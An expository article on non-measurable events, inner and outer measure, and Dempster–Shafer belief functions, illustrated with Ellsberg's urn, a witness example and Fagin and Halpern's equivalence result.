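# Non-measurable events and the bounds that belief functions give them

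## Events that have no assigned probability

Probability theory represents uncertainty by assigning numbers between 0 and 1 to events, but it does not require every event to have one. A non-measurable event is one to which a given probability measure assigns no number, either because the person who built the model had too little information or because no number would be consistent with another condition the model must satisfy. The events that do have probabilities still set lower and upper bounds on what its probability could be. Mathematicians have worked with these bounds, called the inner and outer measure, since the early twentieth century. In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions, a closely related theory of evidence that gives every event a lower and an upper number from the start. Statisticians and computer scientists disagree about how to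 revise the bounds when new information comes in, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may hold a pair of numbers in place of a single degree of belief.

### Probability spaces

A probability model starts from a sample space Ω, the set of all possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. An event is a set of outcomes, and it happens when the actual outcome belongs to it. For a roll of a die, the event "an even number" is the set {2, 4, 6}.

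The second component is an algebra F of events. An algebra contains Ω, the complement of each of its members and the union of any two of them, so if A and B are events, "not A" and "A or B" are events too. For infinite sample spaces, textbooks usually also require F to contain the union of any infinite sequence of its members, and call such an F a σ-algebra.

The third is the probability measure P, a function from F to the numbers between 0 and 1 with two properties:

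- P(Ω) = 1.
- P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are members of F with no outcome in common.

The second property is finite additivity. Its stronger cousin, countable additivity, extends the sum to infinite sequences of events that do not overlap.

These definitions do not require F to contain every subset of Ω. The members of F are the measurable events, and P assigns no value to any other subset, which is different from assigning it the value 0.

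*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2025) follows the common textbook convention of reserving "event" for members of F, which would make "non-measurable event" a contradiction. The literature on bounds needs a wider usage, in which any subset of Ω is an event.

An urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone draws one at random. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) uses the same example with marbles in a bag, and both versions come from a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. The draw has three possible outcomes and therefore eight events. The description of the urn determines the probabilities of four of them: 0 for the impossible event, 0.3 for "red", 0.7 for "blue or yellow", and 1 for Ω. These four events form an algebra, so together with their probabilities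 they make a probability space. The other four ("blue", "yellow", "red or blue", "red or yellow") are non-measurable.

### Two reasons for a gap

Sometimes an event has no probability for a mathematical reason. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, considers a spinner that comes to rest at a random point on a wheel. If the wheel looks the same from every angle, rotating a set of points should not change its probability. The probability of every arc must then equal its share of the circumference, and countable additivity determines the probabilities of many more complicated sets, but not all of them. Given the axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, some sets of points, such as the Vitali set, can have no probability unless the modeller gives up rotational symmetry or countable additivity. On the surface of a sphere, the Banach–Tarski paradox creates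 a similar conflict with rotational symmetry, even if only finite additivity is required. More data about the spinner would not supply the missing probabilities.

The urn has no such problem, since a modeller could give "blue" 0.35 and "yellow" 0.35 without breaking any rule of probability. But 0.1 and 0.6 would also be allowed, and the description of the urn gives no reason to prefer either pair. Around 1990 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed handling this kind of ignorance by putting into the algebra F only the events whose probabilities the information supports, and deliberately leaving the rest non-measurable.

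"Blue" may have a probability that anyone could discover by emptying the urn and counting, but Fagin and Halpern give another example where counting is not enough. Ron tosses a fair coin to choose between his two blue suits and his two grey ones, then wears the rightmost suit of that colour on the rack. Both blue suits are single-breasted, but only one of the grey ones is. His wife Susan arranges the rack according to fashion and her own whims. The probability that Ron wears a single-breasted suit is at least 1/2, but it may have no exact value unless some chance process governs Susan's whims.

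On the usual view, rational degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms, or at least be extendible to a function that does. Li notes that many writers hold that no general requirement of rationality, such as avoiding bets that together guarantee a loss, obliges a person to have a degree of belief in every subset of Ω. Some philosophers argue for that obligation in special cases like the spinner. For the urn, where the gap reflects what the modeller knows, it seems acceptable to leave some events without a probability, since a measure on four of the eight events already satisfies the axioms and can be extended when more information arrives.

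### Inner and outer measure

An event outside F can still contain measurable events and lie inside others. Its inner measure is the supremum (the least upper bound) of the probabilities of the measurable events inside it, and its outer measure is the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the probabilities of the measurable events that contain it:

Inner(A) = sup { P(B) : B in F, B ⊆ A }

Outer(A) = inf { P(B) : B in F, A ⊆ B }

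Every subset A of Ω has both an inner and an outer measure, because A contains at least one measurable event, the empty set, and is contained in at least one, Ω. When A is itself measurable, both measures equal P(A).

The event "red or yellow" has inner measure 0.3, because the measurable events inside it are the impossible event and "red", with probabilities 0 and 0.3. Its outer measure is 1, because the only measurable event that contains it is Ω. The event "blue" has inner measure 0, because the only measurable event inside it is the impossible event. Its outer measure is 0.7, the smaller of the probabilities of the two measurable events that contain it, "blue or yellow" and Ω.

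| Event | Inner measure | Outer measure |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.7 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red or blue | 0.3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 0.3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the example of Ron's suits, the measurable event "heads" lies inside "single-breasted", and the only measurable event that contains "single-breasted" is the whole space, so the bounds are 1/2 and 1.

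Inner measure is not a probability, because it is not additive. "Blue" and "red or yellow" are complements, so their probabilities would have to sum to 1, but their inner measures sum to 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. Similarly, "blue" and "yellow" each have inner measure 0, yet their union has inner measure 0.7. This happens because a measurable event can fit inside a union without fitting inside either part, as "blue or yellow" does here. For events with no outcome in common, the inner measure of the union is at least the sum of the inner measures. Halpern notes that lower bounds of this kind always have this property, and that the inequality is reversed for upper bounds.

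The shortfall has a meaning. A measurable event B contains A exactly when the complement of B lies inside the complement of A, so

Outer(A) = 1 − Inner(not A).

Inner(A) + Inner(not A) therefore falls short of 1 by exactly Outer(A) − Inner(A), the width of the interval for A. For "blue" the width is 0.7. Halpern suggests reading the width as the degree of ignorance about the event, as opposed to uncertainty. Someone who bets on "red" is uncertain whether the bet will win but knows the odds.

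If the two bounds of a non-measurable event coincide, they determine its probability even though the algebra does not contain the event. For example, if all 100 balls were red, "blue" would still be missing from the algebra, but both its bounds would be 0 because it lies inside the measurable event "blue or yellow", which would have probability 0. Swanson states that, in general, the events whose inner and outer measures agree are exactly those that belong to F after completion, a standard enlargement that adds every subset of an event of probability 0.

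### The bounds as the range of possible extensions

So far, we have used the bounds only to place a non-measurable event A between measurable ones. Now suppose the modeller assigns A a probability by extending P to a measure Q on a larger algebra that contains A, without changing any existing probabilities. The bounds also determine which values Q(A) can take.

If Q need only be finitely additive, Q(A) can take any value from Inner(A) to Outer(A), and no others. Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras*, prove this for algebras of any size. They also show that any extension to a larger algebra can be extended further to cover every event. For a finite sample space there is a short proof.

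An atom is a non-empty measurable event that contains no smaller non-empty measurable event. Two different atoms cannot overlap, because the overlap would be a smaller measurable event, and together the atoms cover Ω. Every measurable event is therefore a union of atoms. The urn has two atoms, {red} and {blue, yellow}.

For any event A, each atom lies inside A, lies outside it, or straddles it, with some outcomes in A and some not. The largest measurable event inside A is the union of the atoms inside it, so Inner(A) is the sum of their probabilities. The smallest measurable event containing A also includes the straddling atoms, so Outer(A) is Inner(A) plus their probabilities.

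Every extension Q of P gives A a probability between Inner(A) and Outer(A). If B is a measurable event inside A, then Q(A) ≥ Q(B) = P(B). Since this holds for every such B, Q(A) is at least Inner(A). The same argument applied to the measurable events that contain A shows that Q(A) is at most Outer(A).

The last step is to construct extensions of P that reach the ends of the interval. Suppose we pick one outcome from each atom, give it the atom's entire probability, and give all other outcomes 0. Let Q(X) be the sum over the outcomes in X, for every subset X of Ω. Then Q is additive and agrees with P on each atom, and so on all of F. If the outcome picked from every straddling atom lies outside A, only the atoms inside A contribute to Q(A), so Q(A) = Inner(A). If those outcomes all lie inside A, then Q(A) = Outer(A). Call these two extensions Q₀ and Q₁. Their weighted average (1 − t)Q₀ + tQ₁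 is also an extension of P, and as t goes from 0 to 1, its value for A takes every value in the interval, which completes the proof. Cardona and colleagues also put an atom's entire probability on one side in the proof of a related result.

With A = "blue", Q₀ puts the whole 0.7 on yellow and describes an urn with 70 yellow balls and no blue ones. Q₁ describes the reverse. In general an extension gives red 0.3, blue some number a between 0 and 0.7, and yellow 0.7 − a, which is precisely the set of measures that Halpern uses to represent the bag of marbles. (Balls come whole, so only 71 of these measures match a possible urn, but the lowest and highest values are the same.)

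The intervals bound each event separately, so they can omit constraints between events. Blue could have probability 0, and so could yellow, but not both at once, because every extension makes their probabilities sum to 0.7. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) warns against treating the bounds as the whole of a person's opinion. Halpern compares two bags of 100 marbles. One holds at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow, and the other holds equal numbers of blue and yellow. Every event has the same lower and upper bounds in both cases, although someone who knows that the numbers are equal knows more.

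Swanson records that, even on an infinite space, a modeller can add any single event to the σ-algebra and give it any value between its bounds while keeping the measure countably additive. An extension to all events at once is guaranteed only with finite additivity. A Vitali set on the spinner's wheel can therefore have a probability under a countably additive measure, but that measure will give some events a different probability from their rotations.

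### Picking a number or reporting the bounds

A version of the extension result was already central to the work of Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who held that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) presents his "fundamental theorem of probability" as starting from a person's probabilities for finitely many events. The probability of a further event is then either already determined or free to take any value in a closed interval. The starting events need not form an algebra, and this can affect the bounds. Suppose the only possible colours are red, blue and yellow, and someone gives 0.6 to "red or blue" and 0.6 to "red or yellow", and no other probabilities. Neither event lies inside "red", so a lower bound based only on the events inside it is 0. But the two probabilities together count red twice and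 each other colour once, so they sum to 1 plus the probability of red, which must be 0.2. When the starting events do form an algebra, de Finetti's interval runs from the inner to the outer measure.

De Finetti expected people to settle on one number in the interval, although, as Caprio and Seidenfeld observe, he gave no rule for choosing it. For the urn, the obvious rule is the principle of indifference, which treats blue and yellow alike and gives each a probability of 0.35. Peter Walley, a later statistician who helped establish the theory of imprecise probabilities, saw no need to choose. In his view, a person may keep the whole set of extensions and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give the event. He also showed that his method for extending lower bounds from an algebra to all events reproduces the inner measure.

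The case against assigning a single number is that no evidence supports it. Going from "between 0 and 0.7" to 0.35 narrows the bounds although nobody has drawn a ball or looked into the urn. Caprio and Seidenfeld call such narrowing constriction and list de Finetti's procedure among the ways to get it without evidence. The philosopher Henry Kyburg illustrated the problem with an argument that Halpern repeats. Suppose someone assigns probability 1/2 to heads for a coin of unknown bias and treats the tosses as independent. They must then hold, with probability above 0.999, that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, despite knowing nothing about the coin. A careful Bayesian would avoid this by spreading probability over the possible biases. The tosses are then no longer independent, because early heads are evidence that the coin favours heads. Kyburg's argument is therefore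 a stronger objection to a careless extension than to extending the probabilities at all.

Reporting bounds instead of a single probability does not by itself expose a person to a sure loss. The classic objection is that anyone whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms is exposed to a Dutch book, a collection of bets that loses whatever happens. Halpern points out that this argument assumes the person will take either side of a bet at the same odds. Market dealers, by contrast, buy at one price and sell at a higher one. For a person who does the same, similar reasoning requires only that the two prices behave like lower and upper probabilities.

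Ellsberg's puzzle shows the difference in behaviour. Most people prefer a bet that pays a dollar if the ball is red to one that pays a dollar if it is blue, but they also prefer a dollar for "blue or yellow" to a dollar for "red or yellow". No single extension fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Someone who ranks bets by their lower bounds makes both choices, because 0.3 beats 0 and 0.7 beats 0.3. It is less clear how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rival explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which people suspect that the person offering the bet has rigged the unknown part of the urn. A Bayesian with a single probability function could share that suspicion. The encyclopedia also cites experiments in which the pattern appeared less often than its fame suggests.

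## How a belief function bounds every event

Inner and outer measures depend on a probability measure that isn't defined on every event. A belief function doesn't require such a measure, and is usually built by dividing a total weight of 1 among sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose that Ω is finite. A mass function m gives each subset of Ω a number between 0 and 1, under two conditions:

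- m(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set.
- The masses of all the subsets add up to 1.

A focal set is a set that receives positive mass. The mass belongs to the set as a whole, so a mass of 0.7 on {blue, yellow} does not imply 0.35 for each colour. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, interprets m(A), the mass on A, as the probability that the evidence supports "the true outcome is in A" and nothing more specific.

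The belief in an event A is the total mass on sets inside A, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap A:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

A non-empty set that does not overlap A lies inside the complement of A, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). Every focal set inside A also overlaps A, so belief never exceeds plausibility.

For the urn with 30 red balls and 70 that are blue or yellow, the mass function puts 0.3 on {red} and 0.7 on {blue, yellow}. Neither focal set lies inside {blue}, but {blue, yellow} overlaps it, so "blue" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.7. For "red or blue", only {red} lies inside the event, but both focal sets overlap it, so its belief is 0.3 and its plausibility is 1. The belief and plausibility of all eight events equal their inner and outer measures, because the focal sets here are the atoms of the urn's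 algebra and the masses are their probabilities. Other mass functions can have focal sets that overlap or lie inside one another, whereas atoms are always disjoint.

### The axioms

It is also possible to define belief functions without mentioning mass. A function Bel on the subsets of Ω is a belief function exactly when Bel(∅) = 0, Bel(Ω) = 1, and Bel satisfies an inclusion–exclusion inequality for every finite number of events. For two events the inequality is

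Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B),

and for three it is

Bel(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(A ∩ B) − Bel(A ∩ C) − Bel(B ∩ C) + Bel(A ∩ B ∩ C).

With more events, we add the beliefs in the single events, subtract those in the intersections of pairs, add those in the intersections of triples, and so on.

The two-event inequality holds because no focal set's mass counts more often on the right side than on the left. A focal set inside exactly one of the events A and B counts once on each side. A focal set inside both also counts once on each side, since its count on the right is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A focal set inside A ∪ B but inside neither event counts only on the left, so the left side exceeds the right by the total mass on such sets. For "blue" and "yellow" in the urn, that mass is the 0.7 on {blue, yellow}. The same count works for three events, since a focal set inside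 all three counts 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 time on the right.

An ordinary probability function on a finite space is a belief function whose focal sets each contain a single outcome. A single outcome in A ∪ B must be in A or in B, so no mass counts toward only the left side of the inequality, and the two sides are equal. The belief and plausibility of each event are then equal too.

The three-event inequality does not follow from the two-event one. An example in Dempster (1967), *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, can be described with an urn of red, blue and yellow balls in which no colour makes up more than half of the balls. The probability of drawing a given colour has lower bound 0, and the probability of drawing either of two given colours has lower bound 1/2. Any two events satisfy the two-event inequality. But if A, B and C are the three pairs of colours, their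 union is Ω and every intersection has lower bound 0, so the three-event inequality would require 1 ≥ 3/2, which is false.

The lower bounds of a set of probability functions do not always form a belief function. Halpern shows that a set of two functions can violate even the two-event inequality. Among four outcomes a, b, c and d, one function gives 1/4 to each, and the other gives 1/2 to a and 1/2 to c. The events {a, b} and {b, c} each have lower bound 1/2, and their intersection has lower bound 0. The inequality then requires their union to have a lower bound of 1, but its lower bound is 3/4.

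On a finite space, every belief function comes from exactly one mass function. The mass on a pair of outcomes, for example, is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in its two members. In general,

m(A) = sum of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) Bel(B) over all B ⊆ A,

where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. For the original urn, the formula gives Ω a mass of 1 − (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7) + (0.3 + 0 + 0) = 0, as it should. For the urn in which no colour exceeds half, it gives 1 − 3/2 + 0 = −1/2, and no mass can be negative.

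In an infinite space, adding up the masses of points does not always give an event's probability. For example, a spinner that is equally likely to stop anywhere has probability 0 of stopping at any given point.

### A probability on one space and sets in another

Dempster reached these functions by a different route, in a paper that Yager and Liu (2007) reprint in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*. He started with a space X that has an ordinary probability measure μ, and a mapping Γ that sends each point x of X to a subset Γ(x) of a second space S. We want to know which element of S is the true one. We know only how probable the points of X are, and that the true element lies in Γ(x) if x is the actual point.

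If every Γ(x) contained just one element, μ would determine an ordinary probability on S. When the sets are larger, it determines only bounds. For a subset T of S,

Lower(T) = μ(points x whose Γ(x) is non-empty and inside T) / μ(points x whose Γ(x) is non-empty)

Upper(T) = μ(points x whose Γ(x) overlaps T) / μ(points x whose Γ(x) is non-empty)

When no point maps to the empty set, both denominators are 1. The mass of a set A is then the μ-probability of the points that Γ sends to exactly A, and A's lower and upper probabilities are its belief and plausibility. Conversely, any mass function on a finite space arises this way from a space X that has one point for each focal set, with the set's mass as the point's probability.

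Denœux's example is a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness reports that the killer was a man, but the witness is drunk 20% of the time. X has two points, "sober" with probability 0.8 and "drunk" with probability 0.2. If the witness was sober, the killer is Peter or John, so Γ sends "sober" to {Peter, John}. If the witness was drunk, the report gives no information about the killer, so Γ sends "drunk" to {Peter, John, Mary}.

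| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0 | 1 |
| John | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 0.2 |
| Peter or John | 0.8 | 1 |
| Peter or Mary | 0 | 1 |
| John or Mary | 0 | 1 |

Mary's plausibility of 0.2 is the probability that the report is not evidence against her. It is not the probability that she did it, since nothing in the report supports her guilt. Peter has plausibility 1 because the report is consistent with his guilt whether or not the witness was sober, and belief 0 because the report does not distinguish him from John.

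Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, finds witnesses of this kind in a 1699 article by Bishop George Hooper, long before the theory of belief functions. Hooper also had a rule for hearsay. If one witness with reliability 0.8 repeats what another with reliability 0.8 said, the report deserves belief 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because it is evidence only if both are reliable.

The calculation keeps the probability of "sober" at 0.8 after the witness has spoken. Shafer describes this as continuing to believe the original probabilities, in the spirit of the statistician R. A. Fisher, whose "fiducial" argument kept using a model's probabilities after the data had come in. A Bayesian could object that the testimony is itself evidence about whether the witness was sober. Suppose the three suspects are equally likely at the outset and a drunk witness says "a man" or "a woman" with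 equal probability. A sober witness says "a man" with probability 2/3, so hearing those words raises the probability of "sober" from 0.8 to about 0.84. The belief function does not include this adjustment, which requires prior probabilities for the suspects.

Evidence is often more complicated than a report that is either reliable or worthless, so for the general case Shafer imagines a sender who encodes a true message using a code drawn at random from a list. The receiver knows the probability of each code but not which one the sender used. If decoding with a particular code gives the message "the answer is in A", the receiver assigns that code's probability to A as mass. Every mass function on a finite space can be produced this way. Denœux points out that the random choice of code determines what the evidence means, whereas a Bayesian would compare the case to one where chance picked the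 murderer.

The story also shows why the formulas need their denominators. Suppose there are three codes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the message decodes to "Peter or John" with the first, "Peter or Mary" with the second, and the name of somebody who is not a suspect with the third. Γ maps the third code to the empty set because the decoded name is not a possible answer. But the message is true and the killer is one of the three suspects, so the sender cannot have used that code. Dempster's procedure removes it and divides the other probabilities by 0.8, leaving masses of 0.625 on {Peter, John} and 0.375 on {Peter, Mary}. John's plausibility is therefore 0.625 rather than 0.5. This is ordinary conditioning applied to the codes. Dempster could have required every Γ(x) to be non-empty, but he allowed empty sets because they appear when his rule combines independent sources that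 partly contradict each other.

### Dividing the masses

Dividing the mass of each focal set among its members turns a mass function into a probability function. Dempster proved that, on a finite space, the probability functions that can be obtained this way are exactly those that give every event a value between its belief and its plausibility. He called them compatible. As with atoms earlier, assigning each focal set's mass to members outside A wherever possible gives A the probability Bel(A), and assigning it to members inside A wherever possible gives A the probability Pl(A).

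For the original urn, the compatible probabilities are the extensions of its probability measure to all eight events. For the witness, a compatible probability divides a mass of 0.8 between Peter and John and a mass of 0.2 among all three suspects. Mary's probability is therefore at most 0.2, and it reaches 0.2 only if she receives all of the second mass.

Dempster also found the extreme members of this set. Each comes from listing the outcomes in some order and assigning to each in turn all the mass still available from the focal sets that contain it. With n outcomes there are n! orders, though several may give the same result. There are two extreme members in the urn example and four in the witness example. Every compatible probability is a weighted average of the extreme ones.

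Some sets of probability functions have bounds that no mass function can produce, so restricting attention to belief functions needs a reason. Dempster conceded that a reader who sees probabilities as guides to betting might find the restriction undesirable, because a rational person could defend opinions that violate it. He still thought it worthwhile because bounds that come from a single measure μ permit stricter rules for conditioning and combining evidence. The strength of this reason depends on whether those rules are sound.

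### No evidence and equal probabilities

The vacuous belief function puts all the mass on Ω. Every event except Ω then has belief 0, every event except the empty set has plausibility 1, and every probability function is compatible with the belief function. In the murder case, it represents the beliefs of an investigator who knows only that one of the three suspects did it.

A uniform probability would give each suspect 1/3 and "a man" 2/3, although the investigator has no evidence about the killer's sex. An investigator who knew that the three had drawn lots to decide who would commit the murder would assign the same probabilities, but with good reason. The belief functions differ between the two cases, because only the lottery justifies giving each suspect a mass of 1/3.

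Uniform probabilities also depend on how we describe the possibilities. Denœux illustrates this with a puzzle he credits to Richard von Mises, in which a mixture's ratio of wine to water is somewhere between 1/3 and 3. If that ratio has a uniform distribution, the probability that it is at most 2 is (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 5/8. But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3. If this ratio has the uniform distribution instead, the same event, that water to wine is at least 1/2, has probability (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 15/16. The vacuous belief function gives the event the bounds 0 and 1 under either description.

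The belief function achieves this consistency at the expense of being informative. It gives "Peter did it" and "someone other than Peter did it" the same bounds, and would do so even with a thousand suspects.

### Shafer's reformulation

Glenn Shafer attended Dempster's course on statistical inference at Harvard in 1971 and soon became more interested in Dempster's calculus than in its statistical uses. He found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. The nineteenth-century logician William Donkin had written that probability theory concerns how people should distribute their belief. Shafer took this literally and allowed some portions of belief to go to a group of hypotheses without going to any of its members.

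In the preface to *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), Shafer identifies Dempster's lower probabilities with degrees of belief and abandons the idea that they arise as lower bounds on a class of probabilities. The compatible probabilities still exist mathematically, but Shafer no longer uses them to interpret the degrees of belief. He takes as axioms the inclusion–exclusion inequalities that Dempster had derived as properties of his bounds.

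The book also gives every event a number, because it defines a belief function on all subsets of a finite space. Dempster had defined his bounds only for those subsets T of S for which the relevant sets of points in X are measurable, so if some sets in X had no probability, some subsets of S could have no bounds. Shafer's 1973 doctoral dissertation had stated axioms for belief functions on any algebra of events, finite or infinite. But the book began as a paper about a conjecture that concerned only finite spaces, so he left out the more general mathematics.

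Nor does the belief in an event determine the belief in its negation. Applied to A and its complement, the two-event inequality requires only that

Bel(A) + Bel(not A) ≤ 1.

If the probability that the killer is a man were 0.8, the probability that it is Mary would have to be 0.2. But the witness's report supports the first claim to degree 0.8 and the second to degree 0. With no evidence, both beliefs are 0. Shafer lists this way of representing ignorance among the features that attracted readers to the book.

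In *Allocations of Probability*, Shafer (1979) showed how to extend a belief function on an infinite space from an algebra of events to all subsets of the space, provided that the function satisfies a continuity condition.

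## When belief functions and inner measures are the same thing

In the urn example, the belief in every event equals its inner measure. In a paper presented in 1989 and published in a journal in 1991, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proved that every inner measure induced by a probability measure is a belief function. They also proved that every belief function agrees with some inner measure if both assign numbers to formulas, such as "it rained", rather than to sets in one fixed space. Without that condition, the second result is false.

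### From an inner measure to a belief function

On a finite space, the first result has a short proof. If each atom of the algebra has its probability as mass and every other set has mass zero, then Bel(A) is the total probability of the atoms inside A, which is Inner(A). Plausibility then equals outer measure, because each is 1 minus the lower bound for the complement.

Inner measures therefore satisfy the inclusion–exclusion inequalities for any number of events. A modeller who leaves some events out of F for lack of information is working with a belief function, even if they never think in terms of mass.

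### A belief function with no match on its own space

Suppose a witness says that it rained last night. With probability 1/2 the witness was awake and is reporting accurately; otherwise the witness was asleep and the report is uninformative. The space has two outcomes, "rain" and "dry", and the mass function puts 1/2 on {rain} and 1/2 on {rain, dry}. "Rain" has belief 1/2 and "dry" has belief 0.

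No probability measure on this space has those inner measures. A two-point space has only two algebras. The smaller one contains just the empty set and Ω, so "rain" has inner measure 0 instead of 1/2. The larger one contains all four events, so inner measure equals probability. The probabilities of "rain" and "dry" would then have to be 1/2 and 0, which do not sum to 1.

We know the probability of the event "the witness was awake", but this event is not a set of weather outcomes, so a space that contains only "rain" and "dry" cannot represent it.

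### Copying the focal sets

A larger space with three points solves the problem: rain with the witness awake, rain with the witness asleep, and dry with the witness asleep. Dry with the witness awake is excluded because an awake witness would not have reported rain on a dry night. The first point forms a measurable block with probability 1/2, and the other two together form an indivisible block, also with probability 1/2. "Rain" contains the first block and one point of the second, so its inner measure is 1/2 and its outer measure is 1. "Dry" is a single point of the second block, so its inner measure is 0 and its outer measure is 1/2. These inner and outer measures equal the beliefs and plausibilities we wanted.

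The same construction works for any mass function m on a finite space Ω:

1. For each focal set B, make a copy of B that consists of the pairs (ω, B) with ω in B. Copies of different focal sets never overlap, even when the sets themselves do, because the second entries differ.
2. Let the measurable events be the unions of copies, and give the copy of B the probability m(B).
3. Translate each event A in Ω into the event A* that contains every pair whose first entry is in A.

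The copy of B lies inside A* exactly when every member of B belongs to A. Hence

Inner(A*) = sum of m(B) over all B ⊆ A = Bel(A).

Likewise, the copy of B overlaps A* exactly when B overlaps A, so Outer(A*) = Pl(A). An outcome that is in no focal set gets no copy, but the modeller can add one in an extra block of probability 0.

Dempster's construction has the same structure. In the murder example, the larger space has five points: Peter or John with a sober witness, and Peter, John or Mary with a drunk one. The "sober" block has probability 0.8 and the "drunk" block 0.2. "Mary" is one point of the "drunk" block, so its bounds are 0 and 0.2. The probability on one space and the sets in another are thus replaced by an ordinary probability measure on a single space. Questions about the witness are measurable there, but the only measurable question about the killer is the trivial one of whether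 it was one of the three.

In *A new approach to updating beliefs*, Fagin and Halpern (2013) describe a process of this kind, in which an agent picks one of several disjoint sets with known probabilities and then picks a member of that set in some unknown way. The lowest probabilities consistent with this description form a belief function. Copying makes the focal sets disjoint, so every belief function on a finite space can be described this way.

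### How much the proviso hides

The theorem allows the extra points because it is about formulas. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, exactly the same formulas may be true at two different points of a space. In the weather example, "It rained" is true at two of the three points, and no formula about the weather alone distinguishes them. A three-point space can therefore replace a two-point one in a theorem about formulas, with no reference to the change in the theorem's statement.

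In the Utrecht research note *Belief functions and inner measures*, Voorbraak (1992) objected to the claim that the two classes of functions are essentially the same. For functions on sets, only some belief functions over a given space are inner measures of a probability on that space, but all of them correspond to inner measures on refinements, larger spaces that split the original outcomes into finer ones. Voorbraak added that the way Fagin and Halpern assign probabilities to formulas obscures the need for refinements. The objection corrects how the theorem is described and does not affect its proof.

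A belief function Bel on a finite space is the inner measure of a probability on that same space, with no copying of outcomes, exactly when its focal sets are disjoint. If they are disjoint, they can serve as atoms of an algebra, each with its mass as its probability, and any leftover outcomes form a further atom of probability 0. Conversely, suppose Bel is the inner measure of some probability on the original space. The atoms with positive probability are the focal sets of a mass function for Bel. Bel has only one mass function, so its focal sets are these atoms and are therefore disjoint.

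This condition excludes most belief functions. On a space with two outcomes, a mass function consists of three numbers that sum to 1, so the mass functions fill a triangle. The ones that give inner measures lie on the side where {rain, dry} has mass 0 or at the opposite corner, where it has mass 1. With ten outcomes, a mass function can have up to 1,023 focal sets, but an inner measure can come from at most ten atoms. Even the simplest testimony fails the condition, because a report that is either reliable or worthless puts some mass on what the witness said and the rest on Ω, which contains that first set.

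The larger space is acceptable if the question is whether belief functions require a new kind of uncertainty, since it only adds the state of the witness. But if the space is fixed in advance, the bounds that an incomplete probability on it can produce form a much smaller class than the belief functions.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1962, five years before Dempster's paper, the statistician I. J. Good published "Subjective Probability as the Measure of a Non-measurable Set", which compared the lower and upper limits on a person's probability to inner and outer measure. De Finetti's bounds, which he obtained by extending a probability from one algebra to a larger one, are another forerunner. *A note on de Finetti's lower probabilities and belief measures* (Mesiar, 2008) relates them to belief and plausibility. On a finite space, de Finetti's bounds are inner and outer measures, so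 the lower bounds form a belief function by Fagin and Halpern's first result.

Enrique Ruspini proposed in 1987 that the belief in A is the probability of knowing A. To make this precise, suppose that a person can tell the blocks of the larger space apart but not the points within a block. The person knows A at a given point if A is true throughout the block that contains it. The event that the person knows A is therefore the union of the blocks inside A, and its probability is the inner measure of A. The beliefs in A and in not-A can sum to less than 1 because the person may know neither.

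The word "know" fits the rain example less well than it fits some others. The listener cannot tell whether the witness was awake, and so does not know that it rained even if the witness saw it. Here 1/2 is the probability that the evidence establishes rain, whether or not the listener can recognise this. That is closer to Denœux's reading of mass as the probability that the evidence supports a given claim and nothing more specific.

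### Infinite spaces

The first result does not depend on atoms. Let A₁ and A₂ be any two events, and choose measurable events B₁ inside A₁ and B₂ inside A₂ whose probabilities come within ε of the inner measures. Since P is additive,

P(B₁ ∪ B₂) = P(B₁) + P(B₂) − P(B₁ ∩ B₂).

B₁ ∪ B₂ is a measurable event inside A₁ ∪ A₂, and B₁ ∩ B₂ is one inside A₁ ∩ A₂. It follows that

Inner(A₁ ∪ A₂) ≥ Inner(A₁) + Inner(A₂) − Inner(A₁ ∩ A₂) − 2ε,

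and because ε can be as small as we like, the two-event inequality holds. With more events, the proof also needs measurable approximations to the intersections. *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability* (2016) states the general result, which covers every finitely additive probability.

The converse is harder because an infinite space has belief functions without focal sets. One example, on the positive whole numbers, sets Bel(A) to 1 if A contains all but finitely many of them and to 0 otherwise. This function satisfies all the inequalities. It represents someone who is certain that an unknown number is greater than 1, greater than 2, and so on without end. A focal set would have to be non-empty and contain only numbers greater than every whole number, and no such set exists.

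A theorem that Shafer credits to the French mathematician Gustave Choquet replaces masses with something more general. For every belief function on Ω there is a set X with a finitely additive probability μ, and a mapping r from events in Ω to measurable subsets of X, such that

Bel(A) = μ(r(A)) and r(A ∩ B) = r(A) ∩ r(B).

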